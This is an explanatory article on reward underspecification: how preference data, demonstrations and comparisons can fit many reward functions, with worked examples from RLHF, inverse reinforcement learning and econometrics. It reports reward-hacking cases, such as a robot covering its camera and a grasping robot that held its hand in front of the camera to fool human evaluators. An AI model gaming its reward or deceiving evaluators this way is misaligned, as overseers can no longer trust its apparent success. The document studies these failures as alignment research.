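# Reward Underspecification: When Training Data Cannot Determine the Intended Reward

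## Learning a reward from data, and what the data can leave open

Reward underspecification occurs when the data that designers use to convey a goal to an AI system fits several goals equally well. The system can then perform perfectly on everything it encountered in training and still pursue a goal its designers never intended. The problem affects household robots, game-playing programs and chat assistants, because all of them can learn their goals from data.

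Most research on reward underspecification uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries actions, receives a number for each result, and shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. The reward function is the rule that assigns the number, and the policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a thermostat as a simple example. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and one policy the thermostat might learn is to switch the heater on whenever the temperature drops below 70°F.

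An engineer can write the thermostat's reward function in one line, but few goals are that easy to specify. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour of one person's time. Its flip was more elegant than the one produced by a reward function that the researchers had spent two hours writing. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply. In such cases, designers have in mind an intended reward, the function that would score every situation as they want, including situations absent from training. They cannot write it down, so they try to recover it from human judgments.

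### From comparisons to a policy

The usual way to learn a reward from data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip came closer to the desired behaviour. With 700 answers, their simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward.

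For a language model, developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. This is repeated many times. Lambert puts the number of prompts at 33,000 for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT largely copied. Developers then train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward people would give. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(y), for a response y.

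The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and sets the chance that item 2 beats item 1 at p2 / (p1 + p2). If the strength of a response is e raised to its score r, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of response 2 gives

P(y2 preferred to y1) = sigmoid(r(y2) − r(y1)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

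Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the person chose. The penalty is 0.13 if that response led by 2 and 2.13 if it trailed by 2.

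The reward model now takes the place of a hand-written reward function. The language model, acting as the policy, writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that without this penalty, the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

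As of 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages. Developers often use rewards that a program can check for mathematics and code, and use learned rewards mainly for qualities that no program can verify. The Bradley-Terry recipe has hardly changed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model built this way on a 72-billion-parameter network and calls the model's score a proxy for response quality.

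A proxy of this kind is vulnerable to distribution shift, the difference between the situations met in training and those met later. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues) describes this shift as more serious for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes repair a policy as long as the reward model is still sound. RLHF also causes some of this shift itself. The policy keeps changing after people stop supplying new comparisons, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that it moves towards the outputs on which the reward model is inaccurate.

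### A cleaning robot with two unknown weights

One reason a reward model can fit its data but be inaccurate elsewhere is underspecification, a problem that occurs across machine learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. For rewards, underspecification means that multiple reward functions fit the data but disagree about situations that matter.

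A small example makes the comparison with equations literal. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, and that might therefore close its eyes. Suppose that such a robot has the reward

w1 × (room is clean) + w2 × (camera shows no dirt),

where each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The designers care about the room, so the intended weights are w1 = 1 and w2 = 0. Throughout training the camera works. Either both brackets are 1, and the situation carries the label 1, or both are 0, and it carries the label 0. The dirty rooms put no constraint on the weights, since any weights give 0. The clean rooms require w1 + w2 = 1. That is one equation for two unknowns, and every pair of weights that satisfies it fits the data without error.

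Now a cloth falls over the camera while the room is dirty. The first bracket is 0 and the second is 1, so the score is w2.

| w1 | w2 | Clean room, clear camera | Dirty room, clear camera | Dirty room, covered camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The robot in the last row gets twice as much reward for a dirty room with a covered camera as for a clean room, and this reward is consistent with all the training data.

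Comparisons leave the same ambiguity as labels. A clean room and a dirty room, both seen through a clear camera, differ by 1 in each bracket, so their scores differ by w1 + w2. If people prefer the clean room 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a sum of about 1 but doesn't determine the individual weights. Liu and colleagues state more generally that, for rewards of this additive form, comparisons can identify only directions in the weights that change the difference between two scores.

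More data of the same kind does not determine the weights. A million more rooms with a working camera only give the equation w1 + w2 = 1 again, and every candidate reward passes a held-out test on such rooms. The final weights therefore depend on incidental details of training, in this example their starting values. Each training step changes w1 and w2 by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Weights that start at 0.5 and −0.5 end at 1 and 0, which is the intended reward, while weights that start at −0.5 and 0.5 end at 0 and 1, which makes the robot's reward depend only on the picture.

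Casper and colleagues note that several reward models can fit human feedback even with infinite data, and formal work on identifiability makes this precise. Leike and colleagues had written that infinite data would be enough to learn the correct reward if it came "from the right distribution". The robot's training data would meet that condition only if it included examples with covered cameras.

Suppose a person walks into the room, finds it dirty, and correctly labels the covered-camera situation 0. Then w2 = 0, so w1 must be 1. With these weights, a clean room that looks dirty through a smudged lens correctly scores 1, even though nobody labeled that case.

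The choice of questions therefore matters, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for making it. A robot arm first learns from demonstrations, such as carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. An earlier technique detects which features the demonstrator handled carefully and which the demonstrations left underspecified, such as the distance to the person. The method keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features and discards what it learned about the underspecified ones. It then asks the user to compare pairs of movements that differ in exactly those underspecified features, with a note explaining what to look at. In simulation, discarding the unreliable beliefs outperformed standard question selection by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The method assumes a list of candidate features, so a feature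 the designer had never thought of, such as a covered camera, would be missing from it.

The cleaning robot's reward was also easy to correct partly because its form is simple. If we add a third weight that counts only when the room is clean and the camera shows no dirt, the correct label still gives w2 = 0, but w1 and the new weight now share the total of 1 in unknown proportions, so the data again leave the smudged lens case open. A language model's reward can depend on far more features. The representations that Liu and colleagues list have 4,096 numbers per response for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3.

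**One wrong label.** Suppose instead that the labeller sees only the camera image. Labelling is often done this way because a full inspection costs too much. Amodei and colleagues give "is there any visible dirt on the floor?" as an example of a signal that designers might use in that case. The covered-camera image shows no dirt, so the labeller enters a 1. Now w2 = 1 and w1 = 0, so the data determine the reward completely, but it is the wrong reward. Comparisons have the same problem. A labeller who cannot tell the covered-camera image from a picture of a clean room will pick each about half the time, which sets the difference between their scores, w1, to zero.

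In the 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its hand in front of the camera, where it hid the object and looked as if it had taken hold, and the evaluators approved. More judgments of the original image would have strengthened the mistake. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the image so that people could judge depth.

### Underspecified and misspecified

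The robot's reward is underspecified if its training data include no covered cameras, meaning that the data don't determine the reward. If the data include the wrong label, the reward is misspecified, because that label departs from what the designers intended. In either case the robot may end up with the same weights, 0 and 1, and it will then score a dirty room with a cloth over the camera as highly as a clean room. The designers can fix underspecification by adding data on the missing situations, but for misspecification they need labellers who can see the room.

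The two conditions also produce different results when training is repeated from random starting points. If the reward is underspecified, ten trained models will give the covered camera ten different scores. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found this pattern in reward models for language, which agreed on familiar data and diverged on unfamiliar data. If the label is wrong, all ten models will give the covered camera a score of 1. Agreement among reward models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since a shared error in the labels also produces it.

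Whether a reward is misspecified or underspecified can depend on how one reads it. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer writes a reward function for a robot and forgets about lava, which none of her training environments contains. Read as an instruction, her reward is misspecified because it treats lava as harmless. The paper proposes reading it as evidence of what she wants. A reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour in every environment she considered, so her choice leaves open how the robot should treat lava. A robot that reads the reward this way has reason to be cautious.

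A policy can go wrong in the same way without a reward model. Suppose floor sensors measure the dirt during training, so the robot receives exactly the intended reward. A policy that stops work when the room is clean still earns the same reward as one that stops when the picture is clean. Casper and colleagues describe the general case, in which a policy competently pursues the wrong goal because it always coincided with the right one, as when a game-playing agent finds its coin at the end of every level.

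### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Some ambiguity is always present and harmless. Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so no comparison can reveal it. The ranking of responses also stays the same, so a language model trained on the shifted scores would learn the same policy. Christiano and colleagues noticed that their data did not determine the overall level of the rewards, so they rescaled the rewards to an average of zero. The same shift can matter when a robot collects reward at every moment and decides when to finish. A bonus of 5 per moment rewards it for prolonging the job, and comparisons between clips of equal length would never reveal the bonus.

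Whether an ambiguity is harmful depends on the choices the system faces. Suppose the cleaning robot incurs a penalty for time and battery use of 0.3 for cleaning the room and 0.05 for covering the camera. Cleaning then has a net reward of 0.7 and covering has a net reward of w2 − 0.05, so the robot cleans as long as w2 is below 0.75. The weight pairs (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give different rewards for covering the camera, but the robot cleans under both. In a much dirtier room, where the penalty for cleaning is 0.6, the robot with equal weights covers the camera, because cleaning nets 0.4 and covering nets 0.45.

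*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) makes a similar distinction among rewards that omit part of a task. Suppose cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen is worth 1 each. A reward that counts only the attic wrongly ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the attic is worth 3, the same omission never reverses a ranking, because the other two rooms together are worth only 2.

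The number of reward functions that fit the data is a poor measure of risk, because infinitely many always do. The dangerous ones would lead a system to act worse than the intended reward would, in situations it may actually encounter. People can answer only a limited number of questions, and an answer is wasted if it only distinguishes between reward functions with the same consequences.

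## Reward functions that fit the same data however much is collected

The cleaning robot's two weights stayed unknown because every new room with a working camera gave the same equation. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) asked how far this problem extends. A reward is partially identifiable from one type of data if more than one reward function would still fit even an unlimited amount of that data.

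They model a data source as a function f that takes the true reward and returns everything unlimited data would reveal, such as a demonstrator's behaviour in every situation. Two rewards R1 and R2 are indistinguishable if f(R1) = f(R2). Indistinguishable rewards form a group, and a learner with perfect data can find the group containing the true reward but can't tell which member it is. For the cleaning robot, the weight pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 2) belong to one group because each adds up to 1.

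A second function, g, represents the intended use of the reward. If designers want a policy, g takes a reward and returns the best policy for it. The ambiguity is harmless if g(R1) = g(R2) whenever f(R1) = f(R2), because every reward in a group then gives the same answer. A use's ambiguity tolerance is how much ambiguity it can withstand in this way. The cleaning robot's data fail this test, but they would pass if nothing could cover the camera. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly distinguish copying a person's behaviour, which doesn't require the person's true reward, from finding out what the person wants, which does.

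### Moving reward in time

Tasks with several steps have an ambiguity that did not appear in the cleaning robot's labels. At each step, an agent in state s takes action a, arrives in state s' and receives the reward R(s,a,s'). The return is the sum of these rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by gamma^t. The discount gamma is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork and the discount factor gamma is 0.9. Going left gives rewards of 0 and then 10, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going right gives 4 and then 0, for a return of 4. A second reward function that gives 9 for the step to the left and 0 afterwards, with the same rewards for going right, also produces returns of 9 and 4.

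The second function comes from the first by potential shaping, which changes a reward according to the formula

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + gamma × Phi(s') − Phi(s).

The potential Phi can be any function that assigns a number to each state, as long as states that end the task get 0. In the example, Phi is 10 at the left state and 0 elsewhere. The reward for the step into the left state is then 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the reward for the step out of it is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0.

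Shaping gives the agent an extra 9 at one step and takes away 10 at the next. At a discount of 0.9, the later 10 is worth exactly 9 at the earlier step, so the two cancel. The same cancellation happens along any route. The first step adds gamma × Phi(s1), and the second step, discounted once, subtracts gamma × Phi(s1). After n steps only gamma^n × Phi(sn) − Phi(s0) remains, and the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy that starts from s0 by the same amount, Phi(s0), so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds in every environment.

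### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a demonstrator's behaviour. A perfect demonstrator reveals only which actions are best. For example, it always goes left at a fork where left returns 9 and right returns 4, but it would do the same if the returns were 1 and 0. If the demonstrator is noisy, its behaviour also shows how much better one action is than another. In the standard models, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so the proportion of left turns shows that left is worth 5 more than right, but not whether the reward comes on the first step or the second.

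Demonstrations also cannot determine how an action's reward varies with its outcome. If an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 4 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 8 and 0, because the demonstrator chooses before knowing the outcome and responds only to the average. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S'-redistribution. It includes any change to the reward of a transition that cannot happen.

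Comparisons can reveal more about the reward function, depending on what people compare. The table gives the main results Skalse and colleagues proved. A trajectory is a complete run of states and actions, and a fragment is any stretch of one.

| Unlimited data of this type | What they leave open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of a perfect demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
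| Policy of a noisy demonstrator | Potential shaping; S'-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The scale of the reward and the rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |

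Comparisons of single steps from the fork can distinguish the shaped reward from the true one, whereas comparisons of whole trajectories cannot, because both rewards give the same returns. Under the true reward, the first step to the left has a reward of 0 and the first step to the right has a reward of 4, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people choose the left clip about 2% of the time. Under the shaped reward, the values are 9 and 4, and the prediction is 99%. This test works only if people judge a clip by the reward inside it. Someone may instead prefer the left clip because of where it leads, so the learner needs a correct model of how people choose.

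The last row of the table shows that people who never make a mistake provide less information than people who do. Suppose a one-step task offers a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability and a safe option that pays 4. Error-free comparisons show only that 10 beats 4 and 4 beats 0. Rewards of 5, 4 and 0 fit this order equally well, but they make the gamble worth 2.5 on average instead of 5, so the agent wrongly takes the safe option. Noisy judges would choose 10 over 4 in 99.8% of comparisons but 5 over 4 in only 73%, so the frequency of their choices shows how far apart the rewards are. This works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form and each comparison is repeated often enough to measure that frequency.

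Combining two types of data can narrow down the reward function further than either does alone. Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens whenever each type rules out some ambiguity that the other leaves. For example, the expected value of each action rules out potential shaping but not S'-redistribution, while the total reward of each episode rules out S'-redistribution but not all potential shaping. Within one environment, however, most of the types of data they studied leave similar ambiguities.

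### A separate constant for each prompt

Both responses in a comparison normally answer the same prompt x, so x appears in both terms of the Bradley-Terry formula. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, write it as

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)).

If we add a number c(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x, it cancels, just as the 5 added to every score did, but c(x) can differ between prompts. The data therefore determine the reward only up to a separate constant for each prompt, which leaves much more freedom than a single constant for the whole reward model.

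Suppose a reward model gives a correct answer to a mathematics question a score of 1 and a wrong answer −1, and gives a good poem 6 and a bad poem 4. The scores in each pair differ by 2, so the model predicts that the better response will be preferred 88% of the time in both cases. Subtracting 5 from both poems' scores doesn't change either prediction.

This ambiguity is harmless while the policy only chooses responses to given prompts. It matters if developers compare scores across prompts. A filter that keeps every response with a score above 0 would keep the bad poem if it scored 4 and reject it if it scored −1. The ambiguity can also matter in a long conversation, where a response influences what the user writes next. If training adds up the scores of all the turns, a policy can raise its total by steering the user towards prompts with high constants.

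The constant is a special case of potential shaping in which the prompt is the state and the response is the only action. Nothing after the response counts, so gamma is 0 and the shaping formula reduces to R − Phi(s), which shifts the reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

### When the discount or the environment changes

Most answers in the last column of the table are reassuring, but they apply only to an agent acting in the environment where the data was collected. Suppose designers learn the shaped reward at the fork and then train an agent with a discount of 0.3. Under the true reward, going left is now worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 and going right is worth 4, so the agent should go right. Under the shaped reward, the returns are 9 and 4, so it goes left. Shaping still adds 9 when the agent goes left, but the 10 it subtracts one step later now counts for only 3.

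The next example keeps gamma at 0.9 and changes the layout. The left state now leads to a new dead end with no reward instead of to the reward of 10, so going left is worth 0, while going right is still worth 4. The step into the dead end was impossible in training, so no data constrained its learned reward, d. Under the shaped reward, going left returns 9 + 0.9d, which exceeds 4 whenever d is above about −5.6. A learner that assigns unseen steps a reward of 0 will therefore send the agent into the dead end.

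Shaping alone would not have caused this mistake. Applied to the new step, the shaping formula gives 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, which would make the return for going left 0, the correct value. But nothing in the training data makes the learner choose −10. Finding the unshaped reward would not have been enough either, since the agent would still go left if d were above about 4.4.

Skalse and colleagues proved a much stronger result about data, such as demonstrations, that cannot rule out S'-redistribution. Whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose outcome probabilities differ in a new environment, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and gives those actions exactly those averages there, even if the probabilities differ only slightly. For example, an action might lead to two outcomes with probabilities of 50% each in training, but 51% and 49% in the new environment. If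 its average reward in training is 4, the two outcomes could have rewards of 304 and −296, which average 10 in the new environment.

The theorem establishes only that such a reward exists. As those numbers show, when the probabilities change only slightly, the rewards must be enormous to produce a large effect, so a learner that keeps its rewards within a modest range would rule many of them out. The theorem also needs rewards that depend on the state in which a step ends. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, S'-redistribution is impossible, although a form of shaping remains. The reward that a learner arrives at in the new environment then depends on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to favor some functions over others. This is one reason separately trained reward models disagree.

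### Ambiguity that an experiment can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate ambiguities by whether further observation could resolve them. Representational unidentifiability occurs when rewards differ only in scale and offset, which no observation can reveal. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states produce the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also put the constant reward in this category, because an agent that is indifferent to everything might behave in any way. Experimental unidentifiability occurs when two rewards explain the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour in another environment, so observing the agent there could resolve it.

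The fork is experimentally unidentifiable in this sense. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, so the true reward is 0 for arriving at the left state, 10 for the goal behind it and 4 for the right state. The shaped reward is 9, 0 and 4 for the same states. If the demonstrator could choose directly between the goal and the right state, it would choose the goal under the true reward (10 against 4) and the right state under the shaped reward (4 against 0). Observing this choice once therefore eliminates one of the two candidates.

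Each observation of optimal behaviour imposes a set of linear inequalities on the reward, and further environments add more. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities can determine the reward, up to scale and a constant, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. If the experimenter must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time comes close to the best possible result.

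The proof assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally in every environment and that the reward for arriving at a state is the same by any route. If rewards can instead depend on the whole transition, the direct step to the goal at the fork is a new transition, and its reward is as unconstrained as the reward for stepping into the dead end. Changing the layout could never rule out potential shaping applied to all transitions, old and new. Such shaping would also leave optimal behavior unchanged in the new layouts, as long as the discount stayed the same.

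*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction to agents that receive the correct reward during training. Such an agent can still learn a wrong goal through experimental unidentifiability if the situations that would distinguish that goal from the intended one occur only after training.

### The same problem in econometrics

Economists encountered this ambiguity before most machine learning researchers did. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how dynamic discrete choice in economics and inverse reinforcement learning in machine learning use nearly the same mathematics to infer preferences from sequences of choices. In dynamic discrete choice, behaviour looks random because the decision-maker knows something the researcher cannot see. In the most common version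 of inverse reinforcement learning, the agent receives a bonus for varying its actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that both models give the same choice probabilities under standard assumptions, so researchers cannot tell which is right from choices alone, however many they record.

Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that two reward functions with the same choice probabilities can differ only by a state-dependent potential. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch gave the corresponding result for inverse reinforcement learning in 2021.

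This problem matters to economists because they often want to predict behaviour under policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Researchers estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict the effects of a lower one. This is the same step as applying a learned reward in a changed environment.

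Some questions can be answered even when the data do not determine the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that the logarithms of a noisy demonstrator's choice probabilities can replace the reward when researchers compare two policies. At the fork, the demonstrator goes left 99.3% of the time. The logarithms of the probabilities of going left and right are −0.007 and −5.007, which differ by 5, as do the true returns of 9 and 4. Researchers can therefore calculate how much better one policy is than another without knowing when the payments arrive, as long as they use the discount and the transition probabilities that produced the data.

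### Assumptions that narrow the choice

To recover the reward itself, researchers need information beyond the demonstrator's choices. The classical method in econometrics is to use an anchor action, whose reward the researcher already knows. Suppose the agent in the left state can either take the 10 or leave with nothing. A noisy demonstrator takes the 10 with odds of about 22,000 to 1, which is e^10, so the reward for taking it is 10 higher than the reward for leaving. The shaped reward gives the same odds, with 0 for taking and −10 for leaving. If the researcher knows that leaving has a reward of 0, taking must have a reward of 10.

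The researcher can then work backwards. If going right is known to give a reward of 4, the odds at the fork imply that going left has a value of 9. The 10 that follows accounts for all of this (0.9 × 10 = 9), so the step itself gives a reward of 0. Kang gives the general proof, which requires an anchor in every state.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization because it doesn't rule out any pattern of behaviour. But its value has to be right for predictions about a changed environment. If the true reward for leaving is −10 and the researcher enters 0, the recovered reward will still fit every choice in the data, but it can lead to wrong predictions once the discount changes. van der Laan and colleagues generalize the method by having the researcher specify the average reward of a reference policy in each state rather than one action's reward, though the researcher has to justify that average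 too.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to separate the reward from the potential using the data. It trains a network, with one part for the reward and another for the potential, to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the agent's. According to Kang, this recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the transitions connect the states and the data cover them, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. If any condition fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

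Anchors can also help with reward models for language. Fang and colleagues study a model that gives each response an average score and a spread that represents disagreement between people. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling all the averages and all the spreads leaves every predicted preference unchanged. To determine both, they label individual responses by whether their quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. If 84% of judgments put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, a bell-shaped distribution must have an average of 1 and a spread of 1.

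The thresholds are the same for every prompt, so they also remove the separate constants. The method assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the labels refer to the same underlying quality as the comparisons. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the labels from other reward models or language-model judges, so the scale is only as good as those sources.

A different approach is to prefer rewards with a simple structure. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that change over time, where the ambiguity recurs at every step. One of their algorithms provably finds a reward that explains the behaviour with the fewest changes, but this is the true reward only if the true reward changes rarely and no other reward explains the behaviour with as few changes. Another method looks for a reward built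 from as few features as possible.

If the same reward function applies to several tasks, observations from those tasks narrow the set of candidate rewards without requiring a preference for simpler ones. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses multiple tasks in this way to help an agent act well in new ones. Earlier work mostly aimed to reproduce behaviour in environments where it had already been observed.

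Richer feedback does not always reduce the ambiguity. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer that two options are incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. They then infer a separate reward for each objective. With two objectives, even ideal data cannot determine which inferred reward belongs to which objective or how strongly the objectives conflict.

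With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the same data, because the model uses only the total difference between two options and how unevenly that difference is spread across the objectives. An option that gains 2 in speed and loses 1 each in safety and comfort has the same total and the same unevenness as one that gains 1.73 in speed, loses 1.73 in safety and leaves comfort unchanged. The data still determine the sum of the objectives, so this ambiguity doesn't affect a policy that maximizes the sum. It can affect a policy that gives safety extra weight, because the learner may not have found an objective that corresponds to safety.

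Using several demonstrators instead of several tasks can also narrow the set of possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each demonstrator comes with a stated level of imperfection. Each level puts a linear constraint on the reward, so adding demonstrators can shrink the set of rewards that satisfy all the constraints but never enlarge it. One of the paper's guarantees holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators together cover enough of the environment. However, the stated levels have to be correct, and imperfection is measured against the same reward that the designers are trying to find.

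## Telling what people want from how they choose

A learner can infer a person's reward from their choices only if it has a rule linking the two. The methods described so far assume such a rule in advance, for example that people choose perfectly or with a particular kind of noise, but real people don't follow any such rule exactly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still doesn't finish in time. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take will conclude that she wanted to finish on time, while one who assumes that she planned well will conclude that she didn't.

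Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner can't work out both the decision rule and the reward from behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations.

### Three explanations of the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the learner is given the full policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add no information.

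Suppose a person picks tea over coffee and coffee over water. At least three pairs explain this.

| Planner | Reward for tea, coffee, water | Tea or coffee? | Coffee or water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer: picks the highest reward | 3, 1, 0 | Tea | Coffee |
| Minimizer: picks the lowest reward | −3, −1, 0 | Tea | Coffee |
| Fixed list: ignores the reward | 0, 0, 0 | Tea | Coffee |

To please this person, an assistant should bring tea if the maximizer's reward is right and water if the minimizer's reward is right. If the reward is 0, any drink will do.

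Offering more menus would not reveal what the person wants. The option with the lowest negated number is always the one with the highest original number, so the minimizer and the maximizer choose the same option from every menu. The fixed list can also match them, because it can have an entry for each menu. One extra choice did rule out the shaped reward at the fork, but only because the demonstrator was known to choose well.

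For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Underspecification matters for an assistant that acts on what it infers from people's choices. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the assistant must bring either tea or water. Whichever it brings, that drink might be worth −1 and the other 1, a loss of 2. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, no policy can guarantee an expected loss below half the maximum.

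### Why simplicity does not identify the reward

Machine learning has many "no free lunch" theorems of this kind, which show that data support no conclusion without assumptions. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

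We can turn a program that describes any compatible pair into one that produces the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some useless pairs are barely more complex. In one, the fixed-list planner is just the policy with an instruction to follow it, and the reward is 0. In another, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person would do and 0 for anything else, which implies that the student wanted to miss her deadline.

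Simplicity doesn't determine the sign of the reward either. A program can store benefits and pick the highest, or store penalties and pick the lowest, and the two programs are about equally long. So negating both the planner and the reward gives a pair of similar complexity, but maximising the negated reward would produce the worst possible behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the useless ones. An accurate planner would have to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, so choosing a planner adds information that the policy doesn't contain.

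The size of the difference matters because the standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program length. If the intended pair is 50 bits longer than a useless one, the useless pair is about 10^15 times as probable under the prior. The theorems only show that certain pairs are within some constant of each other in length. Even a constant of 20 bits would allow either pair to be a million times as probable as the other, so pairs of "similar complexity" can have very different probabilities.

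The lengths also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the intended pair, but only if they already knew that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the useless pairs. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex excludes the ones above but allows mixtures that use a fixed list in some situations and a reward for doing whatever the person does in the others.

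### Assumptions from outside the data

The theorem allows the planner to be any function, and most replies reject this premise. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what someone wants and where they went wrong. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, their agreement must come from shared assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which rewards are likely.

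Shah and colleagues tested how well a learner can infer a person's reward under a few such assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This prevents the learner from fitting a different planner to each task, but it doesn't rule out the minimizer. To rule it out, they also assumed either that the person's planning is close to optimal or that the learner is given the person's reward in some of the tasks.

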